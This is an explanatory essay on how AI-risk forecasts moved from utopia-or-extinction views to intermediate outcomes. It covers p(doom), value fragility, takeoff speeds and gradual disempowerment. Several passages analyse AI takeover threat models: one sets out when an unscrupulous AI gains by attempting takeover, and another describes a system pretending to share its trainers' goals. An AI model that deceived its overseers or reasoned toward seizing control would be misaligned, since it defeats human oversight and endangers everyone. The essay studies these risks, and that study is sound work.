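# How expectations of AI outcomes moved from utopia or extinction to intermediate scenarios

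## What does it mean to call AI outcomes bimodal?

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence often describe two extremes, in which machines far more capable than people either end disease and poverty and create a future better than anything in history, or kill everyone. A distribution is bimodal when it has two separate peaks with a dip between them, and for a long time the people who worried most about AI described its outcome in roughly those terms. Since about 2018, and more visibly since 2025, many of them have paid more attention to futures in between: rival powers that hold one another in check, a slow, unplanned loss of human influence, a permanent dictatorship, or a society that copes.

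Most of these people belong to three overlapping groups. AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Rationalists gather around LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning that has discussed AI risk since its early days. Effective altruists try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many consider AI a top priority. Insiders often call these groups "the community", a term that doesn't cover AI researchers at large. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, academics averaged 3.27, industry staff 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from a single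 fellowship in Cambridge, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### A forecast as a distribution

To forecast the future of AI as a probability distribution, a person lists the possible outcomes and divides 100% among them. Here are two such forecasts, with invented numbers.

| Outcome | Two-peaked forecast | Spread-out forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 45% | 10% |
| Survival under permanent oppression | 4% | 15% |
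| Comfortable life, permanently without power | 3% | 25% |
| Ordinary life, richer but still flawed | 3% | 35% |
| Near-best future | 45% | 15% |

The two-peaked forecaster gives the three middle rows a combined 10% and can mostly ignore them when deciding what to work on. Nearly all that matters is moving probability from the top row to the bottom one. The other forecaster gives the same three rows 75%, so a plan that covers only the extremes would leave out most of what this person expects to happen.

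The peaks need not be equal, so a bimodal forecast can be more or less pessimistic. Someone who gives extinction 85%, a near-best future 10% and everything else 5% is far more pessimistic than the forecaster above, but both expect one of the two extremes rather than something in between.

Lovre sketched both kinds of curve in a short essay, *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*. It starts from what Lovre takes to be the standard LessWrong story, which Lovre admits to simplifying a great deal. In that story, somebody builds an incredibly powerful AI fairly soon. If people have solved the alignment problem by then, meaning that they know how to give such a system the goals they intend, the result is close to utopia. If not, everyone dies at once. A plot of probability against the share of possible value that the future achieves therefore has one spike near 0%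 and another near 100%.

Lovre's own curve is spread out for four reasons. AI will probably improve gradually, so weaker systems will change the world, and on balance make it more resilient, before any system could permanently disempower humanity. Machine intelligence is also jagged, meaning that a system can be a superhuman mathematician without being superhuman at everything else. Alignment may turn out to be fairly easy, though Lovre doubts that humanity would then use it for the most ambitious moral projects, such as having an AI carry out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Finally, people will find it easier to trade with AI systems than pessimists suppose.

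Most of these arguments lower the left-hand spike. Gradual progress, jagged abilities, easy alignment and trade are all reasons to expect survival, but alone they could still leave one tall spike at the right, as an ordinary optimist would draw it. The doubt about humanity's ambition lowers that spike, together with Lovre's broader expectation that the future will look like the present, a compromise among many parties. The essay has a rough drawing and no numbers, so it is more useful as a plain statement of the position than as an argument for it.

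### Events, value and opinion

People use "bimodal" for three different claims, and each can be true when the others are false.

Calling AI outcomes bimodal can be a claim about events, that either everyone dies or things go well, and little else is likely to happen. The newsletter essay *(M)ending the World* disputes this claim with a thought experiment about a magic button that has a tiny chance of solving every problem and a similarly tiny chance of killing everyone. If both chances are tiny, the overwhelming majority of futures must involve neither outcome. The arithmetic is correct, but the thought experiment assumes that both chances are tiny, which people who expect extinction or utopia do not accept.

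Another claim is about value, that is, how good the possible futures are. This needs a scale. OscarD (2024), in *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord and adds up the value of the world at each moment until extinction:

V = ∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt

Here v(t) is how good the world is at time t, and T is the time left until extinction. Nobody knows V, so a forecaster has a distribution over it. The shape of that distribution depends heavily on what v counts. Suppose that humanity lives happily in the Solar System for as long as the Sun allows, while AI systems take the rest of the reachable universe, some four billion galaxies, and do nothing worthwhile with it. On the list of events this belongs in the middle. For someone who counts value in proportion to the number of happy lives, it achieves less than a four-billionth of what was possible and lands on the spike at zero.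 For someone who thinks that a flourishing planet is already about as good as things get, it lands near the top. So events can be spread out while value is two-peaked. (The stronger claim that value stays two-peaked whatever anyone does has a name, Dichotomy, from MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, who reject it.)

Conversely, a person may expect either human extinction or survival and still think that futures in which humans go extinct differ enormously in value, because the machines left behind might be conscious and living well, or might be neither.

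The last claim is that people's opinions split into two camps. Field reports two clusters among the experts surveyed, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents who thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. These correlations don't establish that there are two distinct clusters, because a smooth range of attitudes from relaxed to alarmed would produce them just as well. More than three quarters of the sample also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is hard to reconcile with an even split.

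Two peaks can even result from the choice of scale. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it happens to the probability that it doesn't, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2 and 99% about 4.6. Suppose people's estimates of the chance of extinction formed a single bell curve on this scale, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 5. About a third of the estimates would then be below 10%, another third above 90%, and the rest spread thinly in between. A bar chart of the percentages would have a peak at each end.

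### What an average can hide

Surveys usually publish averages, and the average of several forecasts may not resemble any of them. Two pairs of imaginary forecasters and the same five outcomes can illustrate this.

| | Extinction | Oppression | Comfort without power | Ordinary life | Near-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 38% | 2% | 20% | 38% | 2% |
| Ben | 2% | 38% | 20% | 2% | 38% |
| Average of Ana and Ben | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
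| Chloe | 70% | 20% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Dan | 1% | 3% | 6% | 20% | 70% |
| Average of Chloe and Dan | 35.5% | 11.5% | 6% | 11.5% | 35.5% |

Ana expects either extinction or a world much like this one, and Ben expects either oppression or something close to utopia. Each forecast has two peaks, but their average is flat. Chloe is fairly sure of disaster and Dan is fairly sure of success, so each of their forecasts has one peak. Their average has two, as if disaster and success were about equally likely, though neither Chloe nor Dan believes that.

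This effect has a limit, because the average weight on the three middle outcomes depends only on how much weight each forecaster put there. If every forecaster put 90% on the two extremes, the average would also be 90%. Ana's and Ben's forecasts average to a flat line only because they peak at different outcomes.

Unlike a chart of people's whole forecasts, a chart of their extinction probabilities can hide two-peaked views. Ten people might answer 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and each might give all the remaining probability to a near-best future. Their answers would be evenly spread, even though each person's forecast had two peaks.

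### What p(doom) leaves out

The number people cite most often in this debate is p(doom), a person's single probability that AI leads to existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of existential catastrophe covers human extinction and also a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, even if people survive it. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a misaligned superintelligence that takes all power from humans and creates a nearly worthless future, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people conserve giant pandas.

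People use "doom" to mean different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the term generally includes extinction, civilisational collapse and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. But in *quick polls on agi doom*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample was tiny and self-selected, but it shows that even people who use the word disagree about what it covers. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, points out that a stated probability of doom may also refer to the next five to ten years or the next two centuries, and may or may not assume that somebody builds superintelligence.

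Two people can both have a p(doom) of 20%, both mean extinction by it, and still expect very different futures. One might give the other 80% to a near-best future, while the other gives 70% to a world in which humans live on, comfortable but permanently powerless, and only 10% to a near-best one. The LessWrong post *low p x risk as the bailey for low p doom* points out that a 20% p(doom) is even compatible with a 90–98% probability of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, if "doom" means only the most extreme outcomes. People can also give the same p(doom) but mean different things by "doom". Nathan Barnard's *Taboo P(doom)* describes two such people, one who fears that AI will take humans apart for their atoms and another who fears a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and everyone may live very well. Preventing the first outcome would plausibly take different work from preventing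 the second.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, gave several estimates that show how much a single figure can conceal. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lists a 22% chance of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. Of that, 15 points come from systems that humans build and 7 from later systems that AIs build. Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes such as a more destructive war. He put the chance that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future in the same ten years at 46%.

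So 20%, 22% and 46% could each be called Christiano's p(doom). If mass death counts as messing up the future, 26 of the 46 percentage points cover outcomes in which most people are still alive after ten years. If nearly all the takeover risk also falls within that decade, about 15 points involve neither takeover nor mass death (46 − 22 − 9). These differences are as rough as the guesses behind them, but they suggest that a forecast of "extinction or utopia" omits more than half of what Christiano feared.

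### Sorting the middle

Lists of intermediate scenarios have existed for years. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarised twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, including one in which a "benevolent dictator" AI openly runs society under strict rules and most people are satisfied with this. More recently, Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* plotted 26 forms of coexistence by how much control humans keep and how well they fare. Most of the 26 involve humans giving up control, but this reflects which scenarios somebody thought worth listing, not necessarily which ones they expected.

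Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A friendly superintelligence could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. In a multipolar scenario, several AI systems, firms or states hold power and none controls the rest. Whether there is a singleton is a separate question from whether AI has taken over. A democratic world republic would be a singleton without any AI takeover, and AI systems that pushed humans aside could go on competing with one another, with none in overall control.

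Whether an outcome is permanent is a separate question. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat permanent disempowerment as an endpoint distinct from extinction and from irreversible collapse, and note that it could happen without any acute disaster and alongside material prosperity. They also insist that handing decisions to machines does not establish that disempowerment is permanent. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why people could no longer take the decisions back. When values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent, this is usually called lock-in.

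| Outcome | Who holds power | How people fare | Is it permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover that spares people | AI systems, one or many | Anywhere from captivity to comfort | Probably, if no human force can reverse it |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI systems in practice, though none seized power | Possibly well at first, with no guarantee | Only once the routes back have closed |
| Dictatorship with AI enforcement | One person or a small group | Badly, for most | Only if it locks in |
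| Mediocre lock-in | Whoever set the terms | Well by today's standards, far below what was possible | Yes, by definition |
| Multipolar scenario | Several states, firms or AI systems | Depends on whether they trade or fight | Open |
| Muddling through | People, through imperfect institutions | Unevenly, much as now | No |

The column on how people fare is the hardest to fill in, partly because evidence is lacking and partly because people in the same world may judge it differently. *(M)ending the World* borrows two scenarios from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, "Futurama" and "AI-Dystopia". AI remains a tool in both, but its social and political effects are good in the first and bad in the second. According to the essay, the most likely result is a single world that some of its inhabitants would call Futurama and others a dystopia.

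Some intermediate outcomes are also existential catastrophes. Comfortable but permanent powerlessness is better than extinction, though it still meets Bostrom's definition if the loss of potential is drastic enough. Someone can therefore move much of their probability from extinction to intermediate outcomes and still be just as worried about existential catastrophe.

Other rows may describe temporary stages. Someone who expects thirty years of muddling through, followed by either extinction or a near-best future, has a spread-out forecast for the coming decades but a bimodal one for the long run. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, which is consistent with a long multipolar period beforehand.

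## Why did early writers expect either utopia or extinction?

Early writers expected either utopia or extinction because they thought a machine more capable than any person would improve itself very quickly and get far ahead of everyone else. They also thought that its intelligence would not make it good, and that if its goals were even slightly wrong, the future would be worth almost nothing. Anyone who accepts these claims will think an outcome between disaster and success is unlikely. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, people who expect superintelligent AI still commonly think that outcomes are "effectively all-or-nothing" and depend on whether people solve alignment.

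### The intelligence explosion

Early writers started from an argument published in 1965 by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

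How fast this goes depends on whether machines get better at design faster than the designs get harder to improve. Suppose each generation is 1.5 times as good at design as the last, and the first redesign takes 12 months. If every redesign is equally hard, the next ones take 8 months, 5.3 months, 3.6 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to only 36 months. If each redesign is twice as hard as the one before, the first four take 12, 16, 21 and 28 months, so progress slows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to turn Good's idea into a theory of AI risk, later wrote a long report on these growth rates and called the subject an open problem.

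A slow transition to superhuman machines would give people years to live with machines of roughly human ability, notice failures and fix them. I. J. Good expected the gap between the two to be small. He thought it fairly probable that if somebody could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent.

Good also held both extreme expectations, decades apart. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat points out that people who quote Good's 1965 paper usually leave out its opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building a superintelligent machine early. They also tend to quote the line that this machine is the last invention people need ever make without its condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In a 1998 biographical note, which a friend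 later gave to Barrat, Good suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction". Good now thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

Good did predict some ordinary social problems. In a 1962 chapter, he expected machines to contribute to overpopulation by helping to eliminate disease, and to unemployment by designing efficient robots. But he also expected the machines to suggest remedies, so he saw these problems as transitional.

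According to Rudolf and Florence, who argue for more attention to positive visions of AI, the AI safety movement started with Yudkowsky and others on a mailing list called SL4. Its members wanted to bring about an intelligence explosion and colonise the universe. Rudolf and Florence think visions of the upside have shrunk since then, partly because people who consider the danger very high concentrate on avoiding it.

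### One system far ahead of the rest

Many intelligence explosions at once could still end in a balance of power. The argument therefore holds only if one system, or its owners, gets so far ahead that nobody can resist. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

Whether any project gains a decisive lead depends largely on how fast AI improves. If AI takes ten years to go from human ability to something vastly greater, a project with a six-month lead will face rivals nearly as strong as itself throughout. If it takes three weeks, that project will finish before its closest rival starts.

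An early example from Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, involves an upload, a human mind that somebody has transferred from a brain to a computer. An upload that makes itself a little smarter also gets better at making itself smarter. If the process is sudden, one upload becomes superhuman while everybody else stays at a roughly human level, and it can then prevent anyone from following. From then on the world reflects that upload's preferences, and there is no rival to bargain with. (The economist Robin Hanson disputed the likelihood of such a lead in a debate with Yudkowsky in 2008.)

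### Intelligence does not bring good goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Great intelligence therefore need not bring the wisdom that might lead a supreme machine to treat people well. A machine could be brilliant at making paperclips and pursue that goal whether or not paperclips are worth making. Yudkowsky argues that such a machine would choose whatever leads to the most paperclips, in reply to people who expect it to notice its mistake. It would usually keep its goal, since rewriting it would usually lead to fewer paperclips.

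A superintelligence in full control could kill everyone without being hostile to people. In an example from Bostrom, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the people who asked. Extra matter and energy help with nearly any goal, so it is hard to see why such a machine would leave people what they need to live unless it placed some value on them.

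But the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares it to the fact that a gun can fire at many different targets, which doesn't stop people from aiming it. Concluding that bad goals are likely also requires the claim that only a very small range of goals is acceptable.

### Why a near miss would count as a miss

In *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 blog post, Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals reliably and in detail.

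The post describes imaginary minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find a single excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that wanted the right feelings but didn't care whether they matched reality would feel as if it were making discoveries, finding love and helping friends while doing none of these things. A mind that valued everything except subjective experience would make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

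A simple formula, which is not Yudkowsky's, illustrates the idea. Give a future a score between 0 and 1 on each of three features and multiply them:

V = consciousness × variety × contact with reality

If a future's value is the product of three scores, one mistake that reduces a score from 1 to 0 leaves nothing, even if the other two scores are 1. If value were the average, the same mistake would leave two thirds of it. Yudkowsky claims only that some single mistakes destroy all value, and accepts that others may not.

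In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky expects a good future to be full of beings whose pleasures and life stories people today couldn't understand, so he isn't asking to preserve present-day tastes. But wanting a strange and wonderful universe is itself a human value, and he argues that no such universe will appear once no powerful agent wants it. The essay asserts much of this without a full defence, which Yudkowsky writes would draw on three quarters of the posts he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias.

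Each claim in the argument rules out a different kind of intermediate outcome.

| Claim | What it rules out | What becomes possible if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explodes | A long period of adapting to machines of roughly human ability | People find and correct mistakes as they go |
| One system gets a decisive lead | A lasting multipolar scenario | Several powers bargain or fight |
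| Intelligence does not bring good goals | A machine that takes over and becomes kind as it becomes clever | A takeover goes fairly well without anyone planning it |
| Value is fragile | A mediocre future under a machine with roughly the right goals | A near miss gives a fairly good future |

The peak at the good end depends on one more assumption, that whoever succeeds in aiming a superintelligence will aim it at something good for everyone. If they do, a machine that can overpower every rival can also overcome disease and scarcity, and the result may be close to the best possible. But Bostrom warned that a small group in control of the first superintelligence could select its goals, and that the future might then reflect only that group's peculiar values. Most people could live under an oppressive regime even if the machine did exactly what its owners wanted. Someone who accepts every row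 of the table should therefore still leave some probability for a bad future under human control.

### Is value really that fragile?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, objects that in all the usual examples, somebody writes down a list of values and forgets an item. Modern AI systems learn from data instead. A person describing a face in words might forget the nostrils, but a system trained on photographs is unlikely to leave them out. What it learns about faces will be slightly wrong in many places, but most of the faces it produces will still look like faces.

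In the formula above, this is the difference between scoring 0 on one feature and scoring 0.9 on all three, which gives 0.73. The result is less reassuring if there are many features, because a hundred of them at 0.9 each would multiply to about 0.00003.

Commenters on Grace's post answered that nobody knows how to measure closeness between goals. Two goals that look alike to a person may be far apart in the terms that a machine uses. Image recognition gives some support to this worry, because when researchers search for the picture that most strongly activates the part of a neural network that detects cats, they often get noise and strange patterns rather than a cat. Similarly, a system might judge familiar situations well but go badly wrong when it searches every possible future for the one it rates highest. Another reply was that a system might only pretend to share its trainers' goals.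 Training would then no longer move its real goals closer to theirs, and there would be no reason to expect the two to end up close.

Grace also objects that a slightly wrong goal is disastrous only if the system takes control before anyone can correct it. If AI instead gradually becomes a large part of the economy while people keep modifying and replacing it, the outcome depends on how quickly they correct mistakes compared with how quickly AI gains influence. Many corporations and political movements already have aims that differ from the common good, and laws and social pressure hold them in check, if imperfectly. Even if some errors do become permanent, they may be small enough by then that people today would call the result a utopia, though not the best one imaginable.

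I find the point about speed the stronger of Grace's objections.

The fragility of human values is not enough by itself to rule out intermediate outcomes. Someone who doubts that any system will suddenly take control can accept everything Yudkowsky wrote about boredom and consciousness and still expect a long middle period. This objection does not depend on how well machines learn values.

Carlsmith separates two questions: whether a superintelligence would try to take over, and what it would do with the world if it succeeded. Fragility bears directly on the second question, but its effect on the first depends on how hard a takeover is.

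To see why, let a successful takeover be worth 1 to the AI and a failed attempt 0, and let B be the worth, to the AI, of a world that people go on running. If p is its chance of success, and it has no scruples about the means, it gains by trying whenever

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 > B, that is, p > B.

If takeover is so easy that the chance of success, p, is 0.999, even an AI that rates a human-run world at 0.99 gains by trying, so fragility hardly matters. When takeover is hard, whether the AI tries depends on how it rates the human-run world (B). An AI that rates it at 0.99 needs to be more than 99% sure of success, while one that rates it at 0.05 would try with a 6% chance.

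The fragility of value can make B low, because if the AI's ideal future is worthless to people, people's ideal future may be worthless to the AI. Carlsmith suggests that people could raise B by sharing power and making credible promises to treat AI systems well. So even if value is fragile, a negotiated, intermediate future is possible, provided takeover is hard enough.

Carlsmith is less sure that having several AI systems in charge would help. If one wants paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, a universe divided among them is as worthless to people as one full of paperclips. Carlsmith has not found a strong argument for the common feeling that a balance of power would be healthier. Without a decisive lead, a multipolar future is more likely, but it would be good only if people, or some agent that cares about them, kept a share of the power.

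The same reasoning applies between humans. If tiny differences in values lead to enormous differences in outcome, one person's ideal future might be nearly worthless to their neighbour. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has some reason to doubt the extreme version of the claim that value is fragile.

### The intermediate outcomes in Bostrom's work

Early writers did consider some outcomes between the extremes. In 2002, Bostrom sorted existential risks into four kinds, only one of which is sudden extinction. His definitions use "posthuman" to describe a society of beings greatly enhanced by technology.

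| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | A badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone |
| Crunch | Human life continues but never reaches a posthuman stage | A repressive world government halts progress for good |
| Shriek | A posthuman society arises but achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable | The owners of the first superintelligence impose their own values |
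| Whimper | A posthuman society gradually and irreversibly loses nearly everything of value | Competition eliminates whatever is not productive |

Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang and advised readers not to let it "play a dominant role" in their thinking. But he gave shrieks a "substantial probability" and considered the competitive whimper a serious concern for long-term strategy. He estimated the probability of existential disaster at 25% or more but did not split that figure among the four kinds.

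The reasoning behind the competitive whimper resembles arguments in much later work. Digital minds can copy themselves almost instantly, so they could evolve very fast. The activities that people value, such as play, may not be the most productive ones. Agents who spend part of their resources on such hobbies grow more slowly than agents who spend everything on growth. If someone enforces property rights almost perfectly, the hobbyists keep what they have, but their share of the total shrinks. Without that enforcement, they may die out. A society could tax its other members to support them, but it would fall behind societies that did not. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton might be able to prevent this.

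In 2013 Bostrom replaced his four earlier kinds of existential risk with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a dismally and permanently defective form. In subsequent ruination, it makes a good start but later loses everything. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a chapter on multipolar scenarios, in which cheap digital workers push wages below what humans need to live on, while people who own capital may become very rich. The chapter's bleakest scenario is an economy full of technological marvels with no conscious beings left to enjoy them.

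These outcomes stayed in the background partly because Bostrom's lists sorted disasters into kinds, but his practical advice treated them all alike. Under Maxipok, his rule of thumb from 2002, any future is "okay" if it avoids existential disaster. A reader could learn the four kinds of disaster and still use only two categories when making decisions, futures with an existential disaster and futures without one.

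The work of preventing these outcomes also overlapped. Bostrom listed a superintelligence with faulty goals under both "bangs", in which it would kill people, and "shrieks", in which it would keep them in a poor sort of future. A researcher who hoped to give a superintelligence the right goals had little reason to ask which of the two a faulty one would cause.

Expectations about speed probably mattered too. A whimper might take a very long time, and people who expected an intelligence explosion thought it would determine the outcome first. An aligned superintelligence that took charge would also be a singleton, which was Bostrom's remedy for the whimper. This was a weak reason to neglect whimpers, since Bostrom had warned that near-term choices could put civilisation on an irreversible path towards one.

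### Soares's forecasts

In 2022, Nate Soares gave a late and unusually explicit version of the old expectation. He ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. Soares and his colleague Rob Bensinger divided possible futures into seven classes, and Soares estimated the chance of each class under four scenarios: humans build an aligned superintelligence, humans build a misaligned one, humans never build one, or an alien species that has solved its own alignment problem takes over. He called the numbers rough and unstable.

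The table shows the scale and Soares's odds for a future in which humans never build superintelligence and aliens never interfere. Each percentage is one of those odds divided by their total, 73.

| Class | Benchmark | Odds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 10 | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations | 50 | 68% |
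| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 2 | 3% |
| Conscious meh | Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
| Unconscious meh | The same range, with little or no conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1 | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0 | About 0% |

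This forecast has one main peak, at weak utopia. Soares also expected intermediate outcomes in the alien scenario, with most species producing something "pretty good" or "meh" rather than amazing or terrible.

The two peaks appear in the scenarios where humans build superintelligence. If it is misaligned, Soares was highly confident that the result would be unconscious meh, a universe full of things that matter to nobody. If it is aligned, strong utopia follows almost by definition, because the scenario assumes that people have solved every problem of aiming the machine at what they would ideally want. Each forecast has one peak, so combining them gives two. With a hypothetical 20% chance of alignment, about 20% of the probability would lie near the top of the scale and most of the rest at unconscious meh.

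Soares thought intermediate outcomes were likely if humanity never built superintelligence, as in the more varied forecast in the table. But he saw no plausible way for that to happen, so the forecast counts for almost nothing in his overall view, which is mainly why that view leaves out intermediate outcomes.

One commenter who used the same framework disagreed with Soares about the lower peak, giving misaligned superintelligence a 60% chance of leading to "unconscious meh", 10% to "conscious meh" and 30% to "weak dystopia". This forecast is more spread out than Soares's, but it gives no extra probability to a future that most people would want.

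Weak utopia also covers a very wide range of outcomes. Its upper limit is defined by a share of the future's potential value, but its lower limit is defined by a kind of life. Soares believed that doing without superintelligence would rule out a huge fraction of what was possible. If a typical weak utopia achieved half of the potential value, the forecast in the table would have its main peak in the middle. If it achieved 1%, billions of people might still live splendid lives, but the same odds would put about 14% of the probability near the top and nearly all the rest near zero.

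## How did slower and multipolar failures enter the picture?

Writers began to consider slower and multipolar failures as they questioned whether one AI would suddenly become far more capable than everything else. Between 2008 and 2023, they explored what might happen if progress took years and many companies and countries shared in it. Some became more hopeful as a result. Others described new ways for people to lose control, including some in which nobody seizes power.

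### One project or the whole economy

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a local explosion. He thought an AI that could redesign itself would gain more from that than from trading with anyone, and might go from unimpressive to unbeatable while the rest of the world stayed much the same. He compared this to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species no other animal can compete with.

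Hanson expected growth across the whole economy. He thought of intelligence as many separate tools and bits of knowledge, so he expected any project to buy or copy most of what it needed from others. Farming and industry had each made the world economy grow far faster, and in both cases the new methods spread. Hanson extrapolated from those two transitions and suggested that the world economy might one day double every week to month.

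So the two could agree on a very fast transition and still expect different outcomes. If growth is local, the fastest project ends up with no rivals. If growth is economy-wide, a successful project still has suppliers, customers and competitors that are growing nearly as fast, which makes a multipolar scenario much more likely. Hanson later wrote a book about one such future, in which computer copies of human minds do most of the work.

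### How slow is a slow takeoff?

The newsletter essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* credits Christiano with taking over Hanson's side of the argument in his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds". Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and Christiano proposed measuring it by AI's effect on the economy. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

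Even Christiano's slow takeoff would mean much faster growth than today's. For the world economy to double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19% a year. It now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

Christiano's main argument was that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so somebody would build a mediocre general AI before an excellent one. If the mediocre version was nearly as useful, it would already have transformed the world by the time the excellent one arrived. He thought the history of technology supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

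The best argument Christiano knew against a slow takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Humans took over the planet within a few million years of the two lineages separating, while chimpanzees did not get even part of the way. Christiano replied that evolution never selected apes for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make every version of an AI as useful as possible. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises this reply but reports only a slight shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

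A slow takeoff in this sense means AI changes the world sooner, because the weaker systems matter too. The most dangerous systems would then arrive in a world that AI had already transformed, where many other actors owned AI that was nearly as good. Christiano was not certain of any of this and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The word "slow" can also mislead, since a slow takeoff may last only a few years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year, so a government might hold only one election during the whole transition.

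### Superintelligence without a single mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI would be a single agent. Companies mostly delivered AI as services, such as translation, image recognition and search. Drexler imagined this continuing until there was a service for practically every task, including developing new services.

Translation is his example of a service that could be superintelligent and still safe. A translation system might draw on a deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job would only be to turn one text into another, so it would have no reason to make plans about the world's future. AI research could be automated in the same way, with separate systems proposing designs, testing them and monitoring the results. Technology as a whole would then improve itself very quickly, as in I. J. Good's argument, without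 any one machine rewriting itself and getting ahead of the rest.

Drexler still saw dangers in such a world. He thought the services could help malicious people, produce seductive and addictive products, and make it easier to build a dangerous agent. He also thought rapid progress could put most of the capability in a few hands. In his preface, he wrote that problems about what AI systems might choose to do look fairly tractable, which draws attention to what humans might choose to do with them. For example, a dictator could misuse obedient AI services.

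*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several discussions with Drexler, treats his model as important but remains sceptical of many of its conclusions. One difficulty is that a customer may pay more for an agent that runs a whole project than for many services that somebody has to combine. Drexler later judged, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, that his abstract model fitted the facts quite well, although language models had turned out unlike anything he had anticipated.

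### A whimper, then perhaps a bang

The usual picture of catastrophe is a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) called this a stereotype and told a two-part story that he found more realistic.

The first part is about measurement. Machine learning is a powerful form of trial and error, so it will improve people's ability to do things with measurable results much faster than their ability to do other things. For example, a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob to find out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded.

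Christiano gives examples of this from several institutions. A police force that aims to reduce complaints and make people feel safer ends up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Investors who want to improve the world end up with advisers who persuade them that they are doing so. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for anyone to correct by hand, so people automate the corrections too, and these also aim at something easy to measure.

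In this scenario, people do get richer for a time, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Human values end up as only one of many forces that decide what happens, and "not even a particularly strong one". This is an early account of what later writers call gradual disempowerment.

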